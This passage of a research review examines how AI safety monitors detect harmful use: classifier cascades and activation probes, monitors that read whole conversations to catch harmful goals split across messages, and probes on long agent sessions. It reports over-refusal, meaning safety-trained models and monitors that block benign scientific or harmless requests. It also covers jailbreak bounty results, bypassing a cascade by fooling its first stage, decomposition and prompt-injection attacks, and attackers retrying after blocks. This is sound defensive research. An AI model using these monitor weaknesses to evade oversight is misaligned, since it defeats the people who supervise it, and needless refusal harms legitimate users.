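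About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If checking an exchange with the larger model takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of it in the first stage. Newer models and other engineering improvements reduced the total to less than a fifth of the compute used by the single exchange classifier.

A cascade can also reduce false alarms, because the false-positive rates of the two stages multiply, just as their recall does. The gain depends on the stages making different mistakes. If both models wrongly flag the same virology questions, the second won't remove those false alarms. In an earlier experiment with classifiers that read only prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone.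 They think the weaker model removed many more false alarms than correct flags. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested also did better than its language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

A drawback of the cascade is that an attacker who can get the small model to classify an exchange as harmless with high confidence bypasses the large one. Paid attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to Anthropic's cascade, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

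### A probe as the first stage

The final version replaced the small first-stage model with a probe on the guarded model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

The probe gives each token t a raw score zₜ, which is positive if the exchange so far looks more harmful than harmless. One odd token can cause a spike, so training uses the average of the last 16 scores:

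z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This is called logit smoothing (a logit is a raw score before it is converted to a probability). In use, the probe replaces the fixed window with a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, because that requires storing only one number. Its memory is much simpler than that of the probe Alfano and colleagues built for whole agent sessions.

A second change deals with the training labels. Each exchange has one label for its entire length, but the probe has to give a score throughout. A harmful exchange may open with the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the scores for that shared opening towards 50% harmful, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic instead weights the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe already thinks the exchange is:

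loss = Σₜ aₜ × ℓₜ, where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The weights aₜ add up to 1, and τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores. Anthropic set τ to 1. With smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three positions, the weights would be about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%.

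In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty comes from the highest spike in the score. This suits a monitor that runs while the answer is being written, because a single spike above the threshold stops the answer. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining them reduced it most.

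The probe nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier on those attacks, but it flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. This happened even though Anthropic had set all the classifiers in this comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The paper doesn't give the size of the difference, which matters because scientists are the people most likely to send dual-use requests.

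The second stage gives the system a chance to correct such flags. When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe gives a harmless virology question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the question would pass. On the recorded attacks, combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers chose the best weights for that comparison using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

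### Four systems compared

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

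Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the whole-exchange systems would occur about one time in twenty. This is stronger evidence than the exchange classifier's result alone, but the pooled comparison involves more differences between systems. The later systems used newer models, and their attackers faced four new questions and different rewards. These attackers also received sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made their attacks more efficient.

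The last row is weak evidence about resistance to attack. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe's clear advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute.

The refusal rates include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates. They also come from different periods and different guarded models, whose users may have asked for different things. Still, the exchange classifier refused about half as much traffic as the separate classifiers, so there is no sign that it caught more attacks by refusing more.

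### The fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* repeats the two numbers as false-positive rates. But they measure different things:

- The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month-long trial on live traffic, and one conversation can contain many queries.
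- The 0.38% system enforced a constitution on chemical weapons only. The newer one also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to that wider range, its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.
- The first system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, so the traffic differed too.

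The mismatch doesn't entirely favour Anthropic, since comparing 0.050% with 1.74% would give a drop of 97%. The closest comparison is with the 0.073% in the table, which Anthropic measured on production traffic after rebuilding the older design for the wider range of weapons. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about a third.

Refusal rates also change when a provider loosens its safeguards. Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), so these earlier rates do not describe what its users encounter now.

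## Can a monitor recognise a harmful purpose spread over several messages?

A user can pursue a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look acceptable. A monitor that reads the whole conversation detects this much more often than one that reads only the current message. In the main direct comparison, adding the earlier messages raised recall from 78% to 94%, with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. But monitors that read the earlier messages often flagged a conversation before the assistant had done anything harmful.

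### Why one message is not enough

Suppose one user asks for a port scan after admitting they guessed a neighbour's Wi-Fi password, and another asks for it in the same words after saying they run the office network. A monitor that receives only the last message has to treat the two requests alike. If it blocks the message with probability b, b is both its recall on the harmful conversation and its false-positive rate on the harmless one. Moving the threshold changes both by the same amount, and a larger model would have the same limit.

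La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a general version of this. They call a message ambiguous if it and its answer look innocuous alone, but the answer helps the user in one harmless conversation and completes the harm in another. If such a message exists, a defence that sees only the current message can rule out harm only by never answering the ambiguous message, which leaves the user in the harmless conversation with no help.

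A monitor that reads only the last ten messages can miss a deciding fact in an earlier one. La Malfa and colleagues show that no fixed number of recent messages is enough in general. Under their assumptions, a running record, which they call a watchman, is enough if the system updates it at every turn and it keeps every distinction that matters for safety. With 20 relevant pieces of information, the record may have to distinguish 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, but it can do so with 20 yes-or-no notes. Recognising which combinations are dangerous can be harder. A monitor that could only test combinations one at a time might need about a million tests, but if extra information never makes a dangerous combination safe, a single test of everything collected so far is enough.

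The theory also defines errors over histories instead of single messages. A point in a conversation is unsafe to answer if a real answer there could lead to harm even if the system refused everything afterwards. A false negative treats such a point as safe. A false positive treats a point as risky although a harmless user needs an answer there. If the worst-case rates of these errors are δFN and δFP, then over N turns

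probability of a harmful outcome ≤ N × δFN

share of a perfect watchman's helpfulness that remains ≥ 1 − δFP

(The second bound assumes that helpfulness adds up from turn to turn.) A worst-case miss rate of 1% would therefore allow harm in up to 20% of 20-turn attacks. Benchmarks don't give these rates directly, because they report averages and an attacker can look for the conversations where the monitor does worst.

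The watchman result assumes that whenever a harmless user needs an answer, the answer is safe to give. This is doubtful for dual-use requests. The assumption fails if a researcher and an attacker hold the same conversation word for word. The argument against single-message monitors then applies to the whole conversation as well, so history helps only if the two conversations differ somewhere.

### From whether to when

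Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested whether monitors can recognise a harmful goal split across several requests in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, the test was built from harmful tasks for AI agents (language models that act through tools such as email and web search), each split into requests that seem benign, and people checked the results. The monitors were language models that read the growing list of requests and estimated the probability that the whole list served a harmful goal. They performed well even when built on cheap models, but unrelated harmless requests mixed into the list made the goal harder to recognise.

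The test gave a monitor credit for any flag at or before the request that made the goal achievable. A monitor that flagged a harmful conversation at its first message, with almost no evidence, would have received full credit for that conversation.

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark of about 6,200 traces to measure timing too. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from Chen and colleagues and had the language model Gemma 4 write the assistant's side and invent the tool results. The harmful tasks have a median of seven requests each. They also made a second version of each harmful trace with harmless requests mixed in. The other traces cover refusals by the assistant and prompt injection, where a harmful instruction arrives inside a tool result such as an email.

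Each harmful trace has a harm window, which opens when the assistant first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the assistant drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends stolen financial data at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window for split-up tasks is 10 messages.

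Four of the monitors show the main differences:

| Monitor | View | What it judges | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The assistant's latest message | The assistant's action | Every assistant message |
| History, judging the conversation | Everything so far | The intent of all the tasks together | Every message |
| History, judging the action | Everything so far | The assistant's latest action | Every assistant message |
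| Extract and evaluate | Everything so far, reduced to suspicious quotes | How suspicious the quotes are | Every assistant message |

With Gemma 4 as the monitor, they did as follows on the split-up tasks:

| Monitor | Recall | First flag inside the window, best threshold | First flag inside the window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| History, judging the conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
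| History, judging the action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Extract and evaluate | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

The recall figures and the middle timing column are based on a false-positive rate of at most 10%. For that timing column, the researchers picked each monitor's best threshold using the same harmless traces they used to measure false positives, which biases the result in the monitors' favour. For the last column, they set the threshold using 58 other harmless traces before looking at the test.

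### What the earlier messages add

Comparing the two monitors that judge the assistant's action after each of its messages better isolates the effect of history, because they differ only in what they see. The current-message monitor and the history monitor that judges the conversation also differ in the question they answer and how often they run. Between the two action monitors, history cut misses from 21.6% to 5.7%, or from about 229 to 60 of the 1,059 harmful traces with a usable label. Recall was higher with history on all nine models the researchers tested, from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Luna.

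Mixing harmless requests into the second version of the tasks lowered every monitor's recall by only one to five percentage points. That is reassuring for monitors that read everything, although the benchmark didn't include an attacker who adapted to the monitor.

It is much less clear whether history improves the timing. With the best threshold, the action monitor's first flag fell in the window more often with history than without. With the threshold set beforehand, the order reversed on Gemma 4 (21.4% with history, 33.4% without) but not on a second model, Qwen3.6 (39.5% with, 36.4% without). Some of Gemma's result comes from an unlucky threshold, which produced false positives on 13% of harmless traces. But when the researchers redrew the calibration sample 500 times, Gemma's monitor still did better on average without history (32.7%) than with it (26.0%).

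Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. At the preset threshold, the Gemma monitor that evaluates the whole conversation flagged 89% of harmful traces before the window opened and 1% after it closed. The earlier messages that show where a conversation is heading can also trigger a flag before the assistant has done anything wrong.

The monitor that judges the conversation placed only 16.6% of its first flags inside the benchmark's window, but this makes it look worse than it is. It also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request just before the assistant's harmful step. The benchmark counts that flag as early, though in practice it would be a good time to intervene. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the assistant's messages, the share rose to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%.

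Many other early flags mark real preparation. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 marked steps such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's login details. Two marked steps that were already harmful, and only one had no basis in the conversation. Early flags on harmful traces don't raise the false-positive rate either, but they do require the provider to act, or a reviewer to decide, on less evidence.

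Reading the whole conversation also takes more computing. A monitor that rereads a 30-message conversation from the start after every message processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, while one that reads each message once processes 30. Storing earlier computations, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, avoids much of the repeated processing.

### What the monitor is asked to judge

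On tasks split across several messages, a monitor with the full history performs about equally well whether it judges the conversation (AUC 0.960) or the assistant's action (0.952). On prompt injection, the choice makes a large difference. The Gemma monitor that judges the conversation has an AUC of 0.521, close to chance, while the one that judges the action has an AUC of 0.985. A monitor that sees only the current message still has an AUC of 0.921.

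Every prompt-injection trace contains the harmful instruction, including the harmless traces, in which the assistant ignores it. A monitor that rates the intent of everything it reads therefore finds the same hostile text in both harmful and harmless traces. As well as seeing the right context, the monitor needs to judge whether the assistant followed the instruction.

Monitors that judge the action and monitors that judge the whole conversation also treat refusals differently. Pramod and colleagues made copies of 548 harmful traces that end with the assistant refusing at the point where the harm window would have opened. Monitors that judge the action flagged 28–48% of these copies on most models, while those that judge the whole conversation flagged 82–99% on nine of the ten models. The whole-conversation monitors usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently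 because a refusal to help with fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud.

However, the 28–48% isn't really new evidence. The copies share all their earlier messages with the original traces, and the monitors that judge the action almost never flagged the refusal, so their flags are the same early flags as before. Pramod and colleagues count them as false positives because the assistant never acts, but the user in each of these conversations was pursuing a harmful goal. The flags therefore harm no legitimate user, and a provider that reviews accounts might want to know about the attempt. Still, the result shows that the number of flags is a poor estimate of how much harmful help a model gave.

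Guard models did better on the split-up tasks than their reputation for judging messages in isolation suggests. Given the conversation so far and its built-in categories, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 83.4% on the version without added requests. Replacing those categories with the benchmark's own policy raised this to 89.5%. Gemma scored 80.7% on the same version with the current message alone and 95.3% when it judged the action with history. So a monitor with a fixed list of harms can benefit from seeing more of the conversation, and some failures blamed on fixed rules may come from showing the monitor too little of it.

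The benchmark's main weakness is that its data are synthetic. One model wrote all the assistant's messages and tool results, and because it knew the overall goal, it sometimes did things the user had not yet requested. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 traces without revealing the goal, and the conversation monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. It is therefore unlikely that the original traces obviously gave away the goal, but real users and agents may still behave differently from those in the benchmark.

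Language models also labelled where the harm windows start. When a model from another company relabelled 40 traces, it marked the same message in 27 of them. The timing figures therefore depend on a starting point that the labellers often placed differently.

The 10% false-positive cap is also very loose. When the researchers tried 2%, five of the six combinations of Gemma monitor and threat they checked had no usable threshold, because too many harmless traces got the highest suspicion score. By comparison, Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged about 0.05% of live queries. The recall figures show that history contains useful information, but a provider couldn't expect to match them at a false-positive rate its customers would accept.

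### Does history also reduce false alarms?

A test that caps false positives can't show whether conversation history would reduce them. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) comes closer to showing this by running one jailbreak detector on the same conversations twice, first on each user message alone and then on each message together with all the user's earlier ones. A conversation counted as flagged if the score for any turn crossed the threshold.

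| Input | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| All the user's messages so far | 4.23% | 21.95% |

The percentages imply 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, so false alarms fell from 42 to 18 and misses from 9 to 6. The large drop in false alarms makes sense, because a message that looks alarming alone can turn out to be ordinary when read with the messages before it. The drop in misses could easily be luck. The detector still flags more than one in five harmless conversations, so it is far from usable. The tests also covered jailbreaks in general and did not focus specifically on expert biology or cybersecurity.

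Thresholds for whole conversations can also fail badly when the traffic changes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested scores that add up risk over a conversation. A threshold set on one collection of conversations flagged all 120 ordinary chats sampled from another. The researchers then reset the thresholds to catch 90% of harmful cases in their own benchmark and tested them on about 1,000 ordinary chats. One version of the monitor flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of these chats, depending on which edition of the benchmark they used to set its threshold. Another version, trained to ignore surface features of particular attack types, flagged none. Ordinary chats are an easy test, however, because few resemble an attack.

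### Stopping the answer that completes the harm

The harm window suits agents, which do harm by acting, but in a chemistry conversation the harm may lie in what the user learns. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore try to identify the "closure turn", the turn at which the next answer would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far and the assistant's draft answer, then passes or blocks the draft before the user sees it.

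The closure turn depends on the assistant's answers as well as the user's questions. If two users ask exactly the same questions but the assistant gives one of them only general guidance, that conversation may never reach closure. A monitor that reads only the users' messages can't distinguish the two conversations, just as a single-message monitor can't distinguish the two port scans.

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker produced the harmful ones, and a language model judged when the accumulated answers were sufficient for the harmful purpose. A second model checked that judgment and confirmed that the answers had not been sufficient one turn earlier. The harmless conversations use similar technical vocabulary, which makes them a harder and more relevant test than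 ordinary chat.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, user's messages only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 24.7% | 70.8% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
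| TurnGate (Qwen3-4B, trained on closure turns) | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate and the prompted Qwen3-4B are the same small model with the same view of the conversation, so comparing them is nearly a clean test of a learned boundary against a written instruction. Training cut the misses from 70.8% to 17.7% and the wrongly blocked conversations from 24.7% to 16.6%. However, the written instruction was weak because it covered only whether the exchange produced content that "violates safety, ethics, or legal guidelines", with no detailed policy and no mention of information adding up over turns. TurnGate also had the advantage of training on thousands of conversations from the same automated attacker that produced the test.

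The kind of training label also mattered. The model trained only on whether a whole conversation was harmful missed fewer attacks than TurnGate, but it blocked 39% of the harmless conversations and stopped most of the harmful ones too early. Its labels did not show that the opening turns of a harmful conversation can be acceptable.

TurnGate still blocks about as many harmful conversations early as on time. The partial credit that Shen and colleagues give for early blocks implies that these came on average 46% of the way to the closure turn, or around turn 2 if closure came at turn 4. Such a block stops the attack, but at that stage the conversation could often have been a student's.

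For example, in one of the harmless test conversations, a user asked three questions about the sociology of drug trafficking, covering community dynamics, family networks and gaps in border enforcement. Qwen Guard blocked the first answer. GPT-5.2 blocked the second when given only the user's messages and the third when given the whole conversation, while TurnGate passed all three.

Shen and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that a monitor needs to see the draft answer. Without the answers, the prompted GPT-5.2 caught 58.8% of harmful conversations, compared with 21.3% when it had them, but it also blocked twice as many harmless ones. Its instructions differed between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the answers. The trained monitors can't settle the question either, because all of them were given the answers.

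Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap between Llama Guard 3's miss rate of 99.8% and Llama Guard 4's good results in the Oxford benchmark. Shen and colleagues used the guard model's own verdict, which blocked almost nothing of any kind. Pramod and colleagues used its probability of "unsafe" and lowered the threshold until up to 10% of harmless traces were flagged. The tasks also differed. Harm is easier for a guard model to recognise when an agent logs in to somebody else's account than when it is spread over a series of chemistry answers.

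TurnGate loses much of its accuracy outside the field it trained on. When it was trained and tested on chemistry, it blocked 2.6% of harmless conversations and missed 11.8% of harmful ones. When it was trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, it blocked 26.1% of harmless conversations and missed 41.2% of harmful ones. A tenfold rise in false alarms is a serious problem for a provider that wants one monitor for several fields, although Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate. The percentages are less certain than the number of test conversations suggests, because those conversations come from only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless starting questions, with up to 20 versions of each.

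An attacker succeeds much more often when it can try again. Shen and colleagues let their automated attacker see which answers got through and change its approach after a block. Against TurnGate, it reached its goal in 26% of cases after one round of attempts and in nearly 68% after five. The five-round rate was still lower than with the other monitors they tested.

The closure turn is also an estimate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on what the attacker already knows and on which model does the judging. An experienced chemist might need only the last of four answers while a beginner might need a fifth, and the monitor has no reliable information about which of them is asking.

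### Training the model itself to follow the conversation

Developers can also build this kind of tracking into the model that answers. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write out a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation before each reply, score both, and answer fully, answer with caution or decline. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. On tests of over-refusal, the model complied with an average of 93.3% of requests.

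La Malfa and colleagues trained models by having them play attacker and defender against each other, and the downside for harmless users was easier to see in their results. On one public set of prompts, the training cut successful attacks on a Qwen model from 15.4% to 7.3% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma 4, successful attacks fell only from 42.1% to 36.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Their theory predicts this danger, because a model that refuses everything fully satisfies a training objective that rewards only safety.

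## How accurate are monitors that follow long agent sessions?

In a test on long agent sessions, Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe flagged 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a language model reading the same conversations flagged 72.7%. Each flagged between 5% and 6% of the harmless sessions. The probe was better mainly at locating harm within a session. The two monitors were almost equally good at identifying which sessions contained harm, and on single requests the language model was, if anything, slightly better.

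### Why length changes the problem

An agent that writes code or runs servers can work for hours on a single request, producing a long trace. Alfano and colleagues evaluated Iris on 6,282 test sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000.

Much of the text in a harmful session is itself harmless. The published rates imply that an average harmful session in the test had about 25 passages, of which 16 were harmless. This makes it hard to combine thousands of token scores into one verdict. Averaging the scores lets the harmless tokens mask the harmful ones, while using the highest score adds another chance of a false alarm with every step.

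The monitor also has to identify which step is harmful so that the provider's software can stop that command. If the agent refuses a harmful request and goes back to fixing a bug, the monitor's score should fall again so that the work can continue.

### A probe with a memory

Iris reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's own model. At each token it does three things:

1. It takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's middle layers and compresses them to 64.
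2. It uses those 64 numbers to update a memory of 128 numbers, which starts at zero in each conversation.
3. It converts the memory into a harm score between 0 and 1.

The second step uses a small recurrent network called a minGRU. For each number m in the memory, the update is

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) × mₜ₋₁ + gₜ × cₜ

Here cₜ is new content and gₜ is a gate between 0 and 1, both computed from the current token. A gate near 1 overwrites the old value and a gate near 0 keeps it. If the gate stays at 0.01, about 37% of a stored value is left after 100 tokens; at 0.0001, the same share is left after 10,000 tokens. Training adjusts the weights that compute the gate, so the probe can learn which information to keep.

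Iris's memory of 128 learned numbers is a practical version of the running record that La Malfa and colleagues called a watchman, but it isn't guaranteed to keep every distinction that matters. The memory stays the same size however long the session gets, so the computation per token doesn't grow. Iris needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Kimi K3, the strongest language model in the comparison, needs roughly 300,000 times as many per new token. Running Iris on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the same processor as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

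### Labels for passages instead of sessions

Iris was trained on labelled chunks, passages that each contain one request, action or explanation. A language model divided each finished conversation into chunks, then applied the chart of policy questions to each chunk, taking into account the conversation before it. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches of the chart, and it labelled the chunk only if both led to the same verdict. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it, so an alert during the reasoning counts as correct rather than premature.

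The labelling model left only 99 of about 117,000 test chunks without a label, so nearly every borderline passage in the test has a definite answer, whether or not informed people would agree with it.

To find out what the finer labels contribute, Alfano and colleagues trained two copies of a recurrent probe on the same sessions. One learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label per session. The scores are partial AUCs that cover false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

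| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The pattern was the same at two other training settings. A probe trained only on which sessions are bad becomes slightly better at identifying bad sessions and much worse at finding the bad part. TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues trained on closure turns, had a similar advantage over a model trained on whole-conversation labels.

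### Setting the thresholds

Scores for users' requests and scores for the agent's work have different ranges, so a single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Alfano and colleagues therefore set two thresholds, using a separate set of validation sessions. For each type of score, they first found the threshold at which the monitor flagged 5% of harmless chunks. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions. For example, if the first step gave 2.0 for requests and 1.0 for the agent's work, a shift of 0.5 would make the final thresholds 2.5 and 1.5. They also made a version that used 1% instead of 5%.

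This standard is demanding because one flagged chunk flags the whole session, but it is sensible, since a false alarm can interrupt hours of legitimate work.

### The main test

Every monitor in the test went through the same procedure. At the 5% setting, they did as follows:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
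| Iris (recurrent probe) | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Plain probe, no memory | 83.3% | 8.74% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.73% | 93.0% | 6.02% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

Iris leads Kimi K3 by 20 points on chunks but by only 1.5 points on sessions, which is within the margin of error. A provider that only wants to list suspicious sessions for later review would gain little accuracy from the probe at this setting. At the 1% setting, the gap is real for sessions too, with Iris flagging 80.2% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 64.9%. Ties among Kimi K3's whole-number scores don't explain this gap. They put it at a slight disadvantage, because its threshold used only 23 of the 38 false alarms allowed on the validation sessions, but on the test it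 still flagged slightly more harmless sessions than Iris did.

The language models were especially bad at catching harm in what the agent itself wrote and did. Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of harmful assistance, and DeepSeek caught 81.3% and 39.4%. Iris caught 94.7% and 92.4%. GPT-5 had a similar weakness in the test by Hu and colleagues.

A language model can give a harmful session a substantial score and still miss it because the score is below the threshold for flagging. In one test session, the user told the agent to destroy a company's billing records beyond recovery and presented this as routine work at the end of a contract. Iris flagged both the request and the agent's command. Kimi K3 flagged neither, because it scored the request 55 out of 100 against a threshold of 63, and the agent's work 50 against a threshold of 73.

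Iris flagged 10.83% of harmless chunks but only 5.44% of harmless sessions, because about 96% of the wrongly flagged chunks were in harmful sessions. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, compared with 0.80% in sessions that were harmless throughout. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the wrongly flagged chunks, many appeared to contain real harm that the labelling model had missed. Some of the rest may have been flagged because Iris's memory of earlier harm still affected its output after the harm had passed, though the plain probe, which has no memory, also flagged 8.74% of harmless chunks.

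False alarms in harmful sessions will affect few honest users, but they weaken the claim that Iris stops flagging once the model safely refuses. A provider would rely on this behavior if it wanted to stop a harmful step and let the session continue.

Among the 2,828 harmful sessions, Iris's first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10%, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. It never flagged the remaining 6%. Iris was late more often than early, whereas the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested mostly erred by flagging early. A late flag can mean that the first harmful command has already run.

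### How much does the memory add?

Iris and Kimi K3 both had context, so the gap between them does not measure its value. Part of the gap may be agreement with the labelling model, because the same process labelled both the probes' training data and the test. A test with labels from human experts would show how much. The language models also had to apply the policy in only one call per chunk, with little reasoning.

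The plain probe offers a fairer comparison, because it learned from the same labels and also reads Beam's activations. It scores each token separately and carries nothing forward. Even so, it isn't blind to the conversation. A language model builds its activations for each token from the tokens before it, so Beam has already mixed some of the history into what the plain probe reads. The comparison measures what an extra memory adds on top of that:

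| | Iris | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|
| Partial AUC, chunks | 0.884 | 0.835 |
| Partial AUC, sessions | 0.950 | 0.939 |
| Harmful chunks flagged, 1% setting | 65.0% | 50.3% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 1% setting | 1.59% | 1.36% |
| Harmful sessions flagged, 1% setting | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, 1% setting | 0.98% | 0.98% |

The memory clearly helps locate harm and helps a little in picking out harmful sessions. Kimi K3's partial AUC on chunks was 0.781, so the plain probe already achieves about half of Iris's lead over Kimi K3. The two probes also differ in small ways besides memory, because Alfano and colleagues picked the best settings for each type separately. The plain probe uses a later layer and compresses each token to 128 numbers instead of 64.

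With 10,000 labelled training chunks, the recurrent probe, which has a memory, did about as well as the plain probe, and it did better only as the training set grew.

Some ways of using earlier tokens can make a monitor less accurate. The attention probe, which keeps a weighted average of everything so far, had a partial AUC of 0.786 on chunks, well below the plain probe's. This is probably because an average over the whole session changes slowly, so the score stays high after a harmful passage and rises too little when a new one begins. Three other designs that use earlier tokens scored between 0.871 and 0.878, close to Iris. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used related forms of attention in their probes, according to Alfano and colleagues, but with different labels and further changes, so the attention probe's poor result may not apply to them.

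### Easier and harder sessions

The 5.44% false-positive rate comes from harmless sessions that Reflection AI chose to be challenging. With the same thresholds, Iris flagged 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat. The language models flagged even fewer, with one for Kimi K3, three for DeepSeek and none for GLM. But they gave each session one score (or a few, if it was very long), with thresholds set for that kind of scoring, while Iris scored every token and so had far more chances to be wrong. A language model that checked every step of these sessions might lose this advantage.

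Ordinary coding, like ordinary chat, is an easy test for a monitor. For security professionals, the share of harmless sessions flagged is likely to be closer to the rate in the main test, and possibly above it. In that test, Iris flagged 6.93% of harmless sessions from real deployments, compared with 2.48% of those that Reflection AI had generated with an automated attacker.

At the 1% setting, Iris also caught a smaller share of the harmful sessions from real deployments (72.7%) than of the harmful generated sessions (92.1%). A version trained only on generated sessions had a partial AUC of 0.698 on chunks from deployments and outside vendors. Replacing part of its training data with sessions from those sources raised this to 0.836, with about the same number of labelled chunks. Monitors trained and tested only on synthetic conversations, like several in the previous section, may therefore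 look more accurate than they would be in use.

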